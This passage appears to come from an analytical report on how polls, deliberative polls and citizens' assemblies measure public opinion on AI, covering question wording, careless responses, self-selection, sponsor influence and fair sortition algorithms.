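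The share who said "too quickly" was nearly the same in both polls, but "about right" was 8 points higher in AP-NORC's poll than in Pew's, and "too slowly" was 6 points higher. AP-NORC offered no "not sure" option, so people with no firm view may have mostly chosen one of those two answers. The gaps could also have other causes, because the polls were seven months apart and AP-NORC asked specifically about the United States. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to put each version of the question to a random half of the same sample at the same time.

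Pew similarly varies the order of the answers. Some respondents see "too quickly" first and others see "too slowly" first, so any habit of picking the top answer doesn't favour one side.

Offering a middle option can greatly change a poll's headline result. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good, and 52% think it does equal amounts of both. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, which could explain part of the gap. But so many people chose Gallup's middle option that, without it, a majority could easily have chosen "more harm".

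Some poll questions attach a reason to each answer. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten registered voters chose careful development to manage risks, and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, a little under half said competing with China was extremely or very important. Many voters evidently care about the competition but put caution first when they have to choose.

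Other polls ask people whether they agree with a statement, and respondents tend to say yes. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, so it also had a reason to list polls that supported its position.

So far, question wording has changed the size of these majorities more than their direction. In all of these polls, more people leaned towards caution or concern than towards speed or enthusiasm. Opinion is less settled on narrower questions. Only 1% of the Annenberg sample gave no opinion on whether the government had done enough, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Balara also reports little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI.

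General questions also combine views about very different uses, so an official drafting rules for hospitals would learn little from a single percentage on "AI". In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to harm it, while for personal privacy the figures were 6% and 69%. Views also differed by use in a 2023 British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, which Field Reid and colleagues reviewed. Nine in ten people thought AI that detects the risk of cancer was beneficial, but 55% were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants.

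The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, so they could check how stable individual answers were. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's spring answers perfectly predicted their summer ones, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for support for new data centres nearby.

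Some of the instability in these numbers must come from imprecise answers or real changes over four months rather than guessing, because the correlation was only 0.66 even for how often people used AI, a question about their own behaviour. Opinion did change on data centres, where opposition rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which chance could easily account for.

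### Careless and automated answers

Some respondents rush through a survey to collect the payment. Before analysing its July poll, AP-NORC removed people who had skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or given the same answer all the way down every grid of questions. It removed 83 interviews, about 7% of the total. Pew removed seven people from its February survey but used different rules, so the two figures don't show which panel answered more carelessly.

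Random answers do most damage to estimates of rare opinions. If a share *c* of respondents choose at random among *k* answers, and a share *t* of everyone else holds a view, the poll will report

(1 − *c*) × *t* + *c* / *k*

For example, if 10% of people choose at random among four possible answers, a true share of 63% would appear as 59%, a small change, while a true share of 2% would appear as 4.3%, more than double. A report that a small minority wants AI to move faster is therefore much less reliable than a report that most people want it to slow down.

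Duplicate accounts are a greater risk on opt-in panels than on randomly recruited ones. Anyone can apply to join an opt-in panel, and a person who wants more payments may try to open several accounts. Pew's panel accepts only people invited at randomly chosen addresses, so one person can't easily hold many places.

Language models make the problem harder to detect. A program that uses one can answer every question, vary its answers within a grid and wait a plausible time before submitting, so it would pass all three of AP-NORC's checks. If a fraudster ran the same model through hundreds of accounts, the answers would probably lean the way the model does instead of varying at random, and a larger sample wouldn't cancel the error. Someone who wanted to influence the result could also instruct the model to support one side, much as a campaign can file false submissions to a consultation.

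Recruiting by post doesn't entirely remove the risk, because about half of American adults use chatbots and a genuine panel member could ask one to fill in a survey. But each member who did this would corrupt only one response, whereas one person using an open sign-up page could corrupt many.

### People who would never have responded

Despite these faults, a random-sample poll includes people whom an open consultation almost never reaches. In the summer Annenberg survey, 21% of adults hadn't used AI in the past month, and 5% had heard, read or seen nothing about it. Few of them seem likely to fill in a government form on AI strategy.

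Non-users were the most pessimistic group about AI's effect on the country, and 71% of them said the government had done too little to regulate it. The sample included only 253 non-users, so the margin of error on that figure is about 8 points, which still leaves a clear majority. Officials who relied on a consultation full of technology workers and artists could not have learned this.

Polls can also count people who have no opinion. When Pew Research Center asked in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said they were about equal, and the remaining third weren't sure. In the spring Annenberg survey, 42% of non-users and 28% of heavy users were unsure whether federal or state government should lead on regulation. A consultation on the same question would have missed nearly all of these unsure people, because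 people seldom write to a government to say they don't know.

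## Deliberative polls on AI

Most people have never considered whether a chatbot should remember their conversations. Deliberative polls can show whether people's first reactions to such questions change after they learn about the subject and discuss it.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, helped to run all the polls in this table. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.)

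| Poll | Where | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on chatbots, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| AI and false information, March 2024 | Taiwan | 447 | Not reported |
| Meta forum on AI agents, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | About 900 | About 1,000 |
| Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | United States; Colorado | 202; 52 | 273; 67 |
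| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not reported |
| Meta forum on AI glasses, November 2025 | United States | 319 | Yes, size not reported |

### From the first survey to the second

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the 2023 forum, YouGov asked about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. About 5,500 said yes. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, describes the assignment as random.

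The participants had access to briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. An advisory committee had vetted the materials, and its members provided many of the experts.

Over a weekend, participants alternated between small video discussions and sessions with the experts. Software moderated the small groups, which typically have 5 to 12 members on this platform. According to Goyal and colleagues, participants queue for speaking turns of up to 45 seconds, and the group can vote to move on to another proposal. The software also prompts people who have not spoken. Each group then drafts and ranks questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After the weekend, participants answered the questionnaire again, as did the controls, who had received no briefing and joined no discussions.

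### Calculating the effect of deliberation

People's answers can change between two surveys even if they don't deliberate. They may read news about AI in the meantime, or the first questionnaire may set them thinking. Researchers therefore subtract the change in the control group:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Each term is a group's average rating of a proposal, from 0 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support. One proposal in the 2023 forum was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer the best experience, even without informing them. The average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15 among American participants and from 5.14 to 4.77 among American controls, so the effect was

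(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues give −0.595, calculated from unrounded figures. The control group only filled in a questionnaire twice, but its rating fell almost two-fifths as much as the participants' did.

American participants' average ratings changed significantly, meaning by more than chance would readily explain, on 16 of the 36 proposals in the comparison. The change differed significantly from the control group's on only four, partly because comparing two changes is noisier than measuring one. Across all four countries, 30 of 144 effects were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Deliberation evidently changed some opinions, but most average ratings showed no clear effect.

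The table gives six of the American results, with average ratings before and after.

| Proposal | Participants | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60, significant |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | +0.51, significant |
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 6.41 → 6.76 | 6.96 → 6.76 | +0.55, significant |
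| Keep chatbots with an entertaining personality to that role | 5.92 → 6.51 | 5.93 → 6.23 | +0.28, not significant |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 6.58 → 6.78 | 6.76 → 6.73 | +0.23, not significant |
| Let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots | 4.40 → 4.55 | 4.67 → 4.70 | +0.11, not significant |

Participants and controls finished with identical average ratings on deleting conversations and on citing sources. The effects are positive only because participants started about half a point lower. Some of that gap may have been due to chance. Survey answers are unstable, as the Annenberg researchers found when they interviewed the same people twice, so a group that happens to give unusually low ratings in one survey will tend to give higher ones in the next.

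The result on using conversations without informing the user is much stronger. The two American groups started almost level and finished 0.6 points apart. The effect was also negative in the other three countries: Brazil (−1.15), Spain (−0.49) and Germany (−0.46, not significant).

People can change their minds without changing the average. Goyal and colleagues ranked people from the strongest opponent to the strongest supporter of each proposal, before and after the forum. On 93% of the questions, the order changed more among participants than among controls. This suggests that some people became more favourable while others became less so, though careless answers at the end of a long weekend would also change the order.

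### Results since 2023

The 2024 Meta forum covered 19 proposals about AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted to choose what an agent remembered about them rather than have it remember things by default. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that AI would make people feel less lonely. In 2023, agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen or held steady in all four countries, so a change in one forum may not carry over to other countries or later years.

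The 2025 forum on AI glasses produced some large changes in opinion among its American participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Support for letting workplaces and schools decide how people may use the glasses on their premises rose from 63% to 80%. Support for having no rules in public places fell from 36% to 24%. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%, while support fell only from 18% to 16%. Most of the rise in opposition was matched by a fall in the shares who were undecided or in the middle.

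The fall in "don't know" answers can make a proposal look more persuasive than it was. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, while the share with no opinion fell by about the same amount. The average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, which chance could explain. The rating for glasses that ask permission before recording stayed at about 5.6. The lab does not report how the control group's answers changed, so readers can't calculate the effect of deliberation on these views.

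Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a one-afternoon poll on how large online platforms should use AI against false information. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content changed the most, falling by 27.5 points to 55.6%. Other views barely changed. About 86% still thought the government should bear primary responsibility for improving the accuracy of information, and 85% said the same of platforms, so many people evidently gave both answers.

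The ministry reports no control group, so some of these changes could have come from asking the same questions twice, but that is unlikely to explain most of the fall on disclosure. In the 2023 Meta forum, no control group's average moved by more than 0.6 points on any proposal, and when American participants' average dropped by nearly one point, support fell by only about 10 percentage points.

The October 2025 poll dealt with Colorado's law on AI systems that make or influence important decisions about people. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), organisations using high-risk systems would have had to notify consumers beforehand and explain the decision-making process afterwards. Participants discussed such systems in employment, healthcare and housing, as well as the legal duties of the companies that develop and use them,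 according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Stanford publishes the findings in a separate final report. Even if the samples were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for the 52 Colorado participants and 7 points for the national sample of 202.

The industry-wide forum a month later asked how companies should design and deploy AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed a person's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages, so readers can't tell whether participants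 came to these views through deliberation or already held them. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said in the Stanford announcement that a larger forum with more companies would follow in 2026.

### Who agrees to take part

Self-selection returns when people decide whether to give up a weekend to take part. In the 2023 forum, about a third of the people YouGov surveyed expressed interest, and 39% of those invited attended. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested and 39% had attended, about 13% of those surveyed would have taken part. Everyone surveyed had also already chosen to join an opt-in panel.

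Chang and colleagues say the results are "generalizable to the general population" of each country, because YouGov weighted them by traits such as age, gender and education. But weighting can't correct for differences between volunteers and demographically similar people who declined. Before the forum, about 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, probably well above the share of all adults in 2023. American users were about 20 percentage points more favourable to humanlike chatbots than non-users. If 30% of American adults had used a chatbot, the sample would have overstated support for humanlike chatbots by about 6 points.

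The control group can't reveal this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. The first-round answers of the two-thirds who weren't interested would be a better check.

The control group helps check a later stage of selection. While 39% of invitees attended the forum, 74% of controls completed the second survey, which took much less effort, so random assignment no longer guaranteed that the remaining groups were alike. Before deliberation, their average ratings differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals in Germany. They differed on one in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil, which is close to what chance would produce.

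The German participants were generally more wary than the controls. They rated romantic relationships with chatbots 1.1 points lower and the use of people's online activity 0.9 points lower. Chang and colleagues call the differences small, and the two groups were usually on the same side of the scale. But several effects in Germany were smaller than these starting gaps, so the German results are less reliable than those from the other three countries. In the forum on AI glasses, participants and controls differed on only two proposals. Participants were about 0.8 points more opposed to letting the AI assistant decide how people could use the glasses, both at work or school and in private.

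The Taiwanese organisers tried to avoid panels by sending 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers, and received 1,760 valid responses, less than 1%. They also recruited digital professionals through companies and social networks. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people took part throughout and completed both surveys. Of these, 88% had a college or graduate degree. The organisers had aimed for about 54% to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with the Taiwanese workforce, but 93% did. They weighted the results by sex, age and region, but not by education.

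Self-selection may also affect how opinions change, because participants learn from one another. In a 2021 American deliberation on subjects other than AI, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved further towards a proposal when members voiced more support for it, especially when those members gave reasons. If volunteers lean one way, participants will probably hear more arguments for that side, even if the briefing is balanced.

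### Company sponsors and their questions

Technology companies have paid for several of these exercises. *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* (Malkin and Alnemr) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in the industry-wide forum. Critics can reasonably object that a sponsor has products to sell and may influence which questions participants discuss.

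The 2023 agenda gives some support to this objection. Meta selected the four countries, and the 12 topics all concerned how chatbots should behave or how people might use them. None covered whether companies should release such products at all or what governments should require of them. Participants could favour a chatbot that asked permission to use their data, but they could not vote for an independent regulator. The forum on AI glasses did include a question about whether governments should decide how people use the glasses, so company sponsorship doesn't always keep government off the agenda.

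Organisers may also want the sponsor to work with them again, which is a reason to check summaries against the figures. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that designed and delivered the 2023 forum with Stanford, describes an "ongoing partnership with Meta". Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* says a recurring theme of the Meta forums was that people are open to various uses of chatbots if properly informed. This is broadly true of letting chatbots use past conversations, which 75% of American participants supported after deliberation if the chatbot informed users. But the average rating for romantic relationships with chatbots stayed below the midpoint in all four countries, even though the proposal specified that users would be informed.

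In the organisers' defence, Stanford published results that some sponsors must have disliked. In the forum on AI glasses, only 36% of participants thought the glasses would help them do what they needed to at work, down from 40%. Company-funded forums also give the public some influence over decisions that companies would otherwise make alone, even if the companies choose the questions.

A more specific worry is that these events make people like AI more. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares ten national samples from Meta's 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums. The share of participants who saw AI's impact on their lives as positive rose after deliberation in every sample, by between 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. These figures cover participants only and do not subtract changes among controls.

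Publicly funded polls have found something similar. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a Norwegian deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about the uses. The Research Council of Norway paid for the project, according to NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, so company money can't be the only explanation for such increases. In the Taiwanese poll, which the government paid for, the share who saw AI's impact on daily life as positive rose by 9 points, but the share who saw it as negative rose by 19, apparently because some participants came to expect both more benefit and more harm.

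### The influence of the briefing

Even a briefing writer with no commercial motive decides which arguments most participants hear first. A chatbot briefing that explains personalisation at length but mentions data leaks in only one sentence could shift opinion without containing anything false.

The organisers' main safeguard is outside review. For the industry-wide forum, academics and organisations including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project checked the materials for balance and accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes the organisation as collaborating with the forum, so at least one reviewer was also a partner. Experts with opposing views can correct a slanted briefing, but only if participants think to ask what it left out.

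Most Americans in the forum on AI glasses thought the discussion platform tried to make sure they considered opposing arguments, although 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. These judgments offer some reassurance, but people can't easily notice an argument that nobody has mentioned.

A better experiment could measure the briefing's influence directly. Controls in the 2023 AI forum received no materials, so the formula gives the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a 2023 poll on the state's future, had two control groups and gave the video briefing to only one. The difference between the two groups' changes in opinion estimates the video's effect. Organisers could also randomly give participants one of two briefings, written by people on opposite sides. If both groups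 reached similar conclusions, the objection would be much weaker.

### Informed opinion and existing opinion

If the Taiwanese participants had represented the population perfectly, about 83% of the public would want platforms to disclose their algorithms, but only 56% would want it after an afternoon of discussion. A minister who relied on the 56% figure would be acting on an opinion that most citizens did not hold and might never hold.

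Fishkin replies that informed opinion deserves weight when people's existing views rest on little information. A minister can learn from a deliberative poll that support for a rule may weaken once people hear the arguments against it, but not how people will vote. The difference between informed and existing opinion matters less when deliberation changes few views. American participants' support for the use of their online activity with permission was 68% before deliberating and 71% afterwards, so a minister would draw much the same conclusion from either figure.

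Participants also learn more about some topics than others. In the forum on AI glasses, the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%. Only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, almost the same share as before the forum. This gap may not matter for deciding whether glasses should record strangers, but it would matter in a poll on rules for training data.

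Informed opinions can also go out of date. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Participants' views on the original provisions may therefore not apply to the new ones. General attitudes have shifted too. Before deliberating, 50% of American participants in 2023 saw AI's impact on their lives as positive, compared with 38% in 2025. Deliberation raised the 2025 figure to 47%, still below the 2023 starting level.

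Letting far more people deliberate could narrow the gap between participants and everyone else. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that small-group deliberation has historically gained quality by sacrificing representativeness and reach. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* considers whether technology could make deliberation practical on a larger scale, and Stanford's automated moderator already removes the need for a trained person in every group. But software can't make people want to attend, and two-thirds of the people YouGov surveyed in 2023 did not express interest. A national programme that relied on volunteers would miss many of them.

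## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly takes several days of each member's time, compared with a few minutes for a poll. Most organisers recruit through a civic lottery, in which they send invitations at random and then draw the members from the people who volunteer. The organisers of an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 published figures for every step, which show how many people dropped out and how the volunteers differed.

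The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, balanced by age and sex. The centre's letter asked people to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI and to say whether they would attend a four-day assembly over two weekends.

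| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 7,000 | | |
| Answered the survey | 734 | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Were willing and available for four days | 177 | 24.1% | 75.9% |
| Sat in the assembly | 40 | 22.6% | 77.4% |

One in 175 invitees joined the assembly. Before the organisers drew any names, 97.5% of the invitees had either ignored the letter or not offered their time. The draw was mostly random, though the organisers drew replacements for anyone who then declined.

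The organisers blame the low response partly on short deadlines and partly on the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI. If they are right, the survey over-represented people who were comfortable with AI.

### The volunteer effect

People who offered four days of their time differed from survey respondents in general.

| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Assembly |
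|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Most right-leaning (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

These percentages imply that 27% of graduates volunteered, compared with 22% of other respondents. Among the most right-leaning respondents, 15% volunteered, compared with 25% of everyone else who gave a political position. The gap was largest for Vaud, where 37% volunteered, compared with 21% elsewhere, probably because the assembly met there and residents had less far to travel. Chance could easily explain the difference in education and might conceivably explain the political one, but not the difference between cantons.

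The organisers corrected some of this with a weighted draw. They set targets for traits such as age, sex, education and political position, then adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet the targets as closely as possible. If education had been the only target, choosing 15 of the 87 graduates and 25 of the 90 other volunteers would have given each graduate a 17% chance and everyone else a 28% chance.

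Such corrections involve very few people in a group of 40. Three of the 37 members who gave a political position (8.1%) were strongly right-leaning, and without any correction there would probably have been two or three. Eight members came from Jura, a canton with roughly one in thirty of the region's people.

A weighted draw can't correct for traits that the organisers leave out, such as interest in AI. Suppose half of graduates and half of non-graduates are keen on AI, and keen people volunteer three times as often. Three-quarters of the volunteers in each group will then be keen. About three-quarters of the assembly will also be keen, whatever mix of graduates and non-graduates the organisers draw.

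The Swiss organisers could have checked for this problem, because their survey asked all 734 respondents how familiar they were with AI and how they felt about it. Their report compares volunteers with all respondents on education, politics and canton, but not on these answers. They could also have set a target for attitudes to AI, although that would have matched the assembly only to the survey's respondents.

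At least one trait that the selection did not target seems to have affected who took part. The members voted regularly in referendums, whereas only about half of eligible Swiss citizens typically vote, so the members may have been more interested in politics than most people. The organisers interpret the members' regular voting as a sign of "strong social and democratic anchoring".

### How software picks the members

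Organisers often set quotas on several traits at once and use software to find a group that meets them all. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied a widely used program called LEGACY in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021). It added people one at a time, avoiding anyone whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid group but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. In eight of the ten real assemblies they examined, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.32% chance. People with many over-represented traits had the lowest chances.

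The researchers' own program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. Suppose an assembly of two must contain exactly one graduate and exactly one left-leaning person. The volunteers are nine left-leaning graduates, one left-leaning non-graduate, one right-leaning graduate and one right-leaning non-graduate. A left-leaning graduate can sit only with the right-leaning non-graduate, and the other two can sit only with each other.

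Choosing between these two arrangements by coin toss would give each of the nine left-leaning graduates a 5.6% chance of being seated and everyone else a 50% chance. LEXIMIN would instead seat one of the nine 90% of the time, so each of them would have a 10% chance and nobody would have a lower one.

Real assemblies have too many valid groups to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and computes the fairest way to draw among them. It then searches for another group that would make the draw fairer, repeats this until no such group exists, and draws one group at random. In the assembly with the most volunteers, 1,727 for 110 seats, this raised the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. The average chance was 6.4%.

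The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers used LEXIMIN's results to prepare 1,000 equally likely groups, numbered 000 to 999, and picked one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the groups included them.

LEXIMIN can reward people for lying about their traits, a weakness that *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces to its lack of any limit on high chances of selection. In the example above, the right-leaning non-graduate has a 90% chance of a seat. A left-leaning graduate who lied about both traits would raise their chance from 10% to 44%. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit, instead of making everyone's chances as equal as possible.

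All this work concerns how to select fairly among volunteers. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) covers the earlier step of distributing invitations fairly across towns. Neither step can bring in people who ignore the invitation.

### What the Swiss assembly added to the survey

On the first weekend, the 40 members heard from experts and two national politicians and identified eight clusters of issues. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five issues and wrote proposals on each. The organisers count 20 proposals, but the English translation of their report lists 19. The survey had covered many of the same subjects.

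| Subject | Survey answers | Assembly's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Public control of AI | 70% wanted the authorities to regulate AI's development strictly | A federal AI office, legislation and an independent audit body |
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% very or extremely concerned | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Personal data | 65% very or extremely concerned; 36% of priority choices | Courses on data protection, with audits of good practice |
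| Telling humans from machines | 90% wanted AI systems to identify themselves | A label proving that a human made a work |
| Jobs | 59% very or extremely concerned; 9% of priority choices | A tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, and help with retraining |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% very or extremely concerned; 21% of priority choices | None specifically |
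| Copyright | No question | A right for authors to refuse AI use of their work, and stronger copyright |

(The survey let people choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and the "priority choices" are shares of all the choices they made.)

Survey respondents and assembly members agreed most clearly on the need for public oversight. The assembly members added specific ways to provide it, such as a new federal office. They also raised subjects the questionnaire had missed, including copyright, dependency on AI, and funding for sports clubs and theatre to encourage people to spend time together.

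The assembly and the survey respondents differed in how much they emphasized several subjects. The assembly made work one of its five main issues, although few survey respondents had made it a priority. It included personal data, the survey's top priority, in a wider issue about responsible practices. None of its proposals dealt directly with uncontrollable AI, though the members called in their opening message for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously.

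Deliberation may have caused these differences, but they may also reflect the different tasks, since members chose five issues together while each survey respondent could choose only two priorities. The 40 members may also have started with different views from the other respondents. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have to compare members' original survey answers with everyone else's and then ask members the same questions again.

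In an exit survey of 39 members of the Swiss assembly, the average member reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Several deliberative polls found a similar change. The Swiss organisers had no control group, so they can't tell how much of the change the assembly caused.

### Assemblies in Germany and the United States

Two regional assemblies in 2026 dealt with narrower questions about public services. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the parliament asked one assembly how digital progress and AI could help people live independently into old age. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that the organisers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over. Of these, 376 (7.5%) applied, and 78 of the applicants, about one in five, received seats. They met on eight days between April and June.

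They recommended a chatbot that would be a central contact point for questions about long-term care and could help people apply for services. They wanted local staff, such as neighbourhood nurses, to work alongside it. Other proposals included minimum standards for care apps and widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve staff.

The organisers matched the members to the population by age, gender, origin, education and size of community. But many members had worked in healthcare or cared for relatives, according to Mehr Demokratie, an association that campaigns for citizens' assemblies. Such experience is common, so this alone doesn't prove self-selection. Still, people who had looked after a parent probably had more reason to apply. They also had useful knowledge, so self-selection could make the assembly less representative but better informed.

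In Snohomish County, near Seattle, residents advised the council on how local government should use AI. The organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Greene Barrett's *A NEW WAY TO HEAR FROM THE PUBLIC*. They planned for 40 members, but 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of participants as 40. Even if quotas balance a group of 40, the 29 who remain may not be balanced.

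The members spent about 40 hours over three weekends and received $500 each, plus childcare. This is about $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington State's minimum wage. The payment would help with expenses but wouldn't fully replace the wages of someone who missed weekend shifts to attend.

Some members came because they already had strong views. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) quotes one member who joined because she was "very against AI" and another, a software engineer, who used it every day. A facilitator told KNKX that the assembly was much more representative than ordinary public meetings, which often attract older, retired homeowners. That may well be true of age and housing, but it is little evidence that members' views on AI matched the county's.

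The members passed 35 recommendations. They wanted people to make all final decisions, county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a new oversight board to include independent experts and residents. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that they wanted the county to test new systems in pilot projects before using them widely.

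Other events have had similar names or covered related subjects. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia and the wider public. The event brought together people with a stake in the subject rather than trying to mirror the population, though its report called for a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) reports that about 65 Brussels residents were due to discuss responsible digital technology in autumn 2026.

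### Small numbers and missing percentages

Even a perfectly random group of 40 people is a poor measure of public opinion. If the group split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 15 points. A view held by 5% of the population would also have a 13% chance of being absent from the group, and a 23% chance of being absent from a random group of 29.

Quotas reduce this risk for the traits they cover. A quota for older people, for example, ensures that some take part. Defenders of assemblies can also reply that members are there to develop proposals, and that a proposal isn't better because more people wrote it, just as an argument in an open consultation isn't.

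That reply is weaker when a vote decides which proposals survive. The Snohomish members required 80% support, and a proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job received 79%. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes, one short of passing. Eleven of the planned 40 members were missing, so the result could easily have depended on who had dropped out.

The organisers noticed that different small groups in Snohomish had produced similar ideas. Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius, which ran the assembly, told Greene Barrett that this suggested the ideas would have broad appeal. But the groups had heard the same experts, and facilitators had moved people between tables, so some agreement was to be expected. A better test would be to run two assemblies on the same question, each with its own members and experts.

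An official who wants to know how many people support a proposal will learn little from most assemblies. The Swiss members voted to choose between some proposals, but the organisers' report gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether 21 members or all 40 supported the copyright proposal. Even a full count would show only what a few dozen volunteers thought after several days of discussion.

Snohomish did produce percentages, and they show how a high threshold can favour general statements. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only if it judges AI to be the best solution after weighing factors such as accuracy and accountability. The software engineer and the opponent of AI could both accept that while disagreeing about almost every actual use. Members had more trouble agreeing on specifics. When one group proposed that the county stop using any system with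 an error rate above 15%, others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

The organisers partly addressed this by including several dozen proposals with between 50% and 80% support in the final report. This gives the council some idea of where members disagreed. The council could poll a random sample of residents on the disputed proposals to find out how many agree with them.

### Who chooses the questions and experts

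As in deliberative polls, organisers can influence the results through the information they provide. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and helped pay for it. One of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the main introduction to AI and spoke again the next day. The members later proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient.

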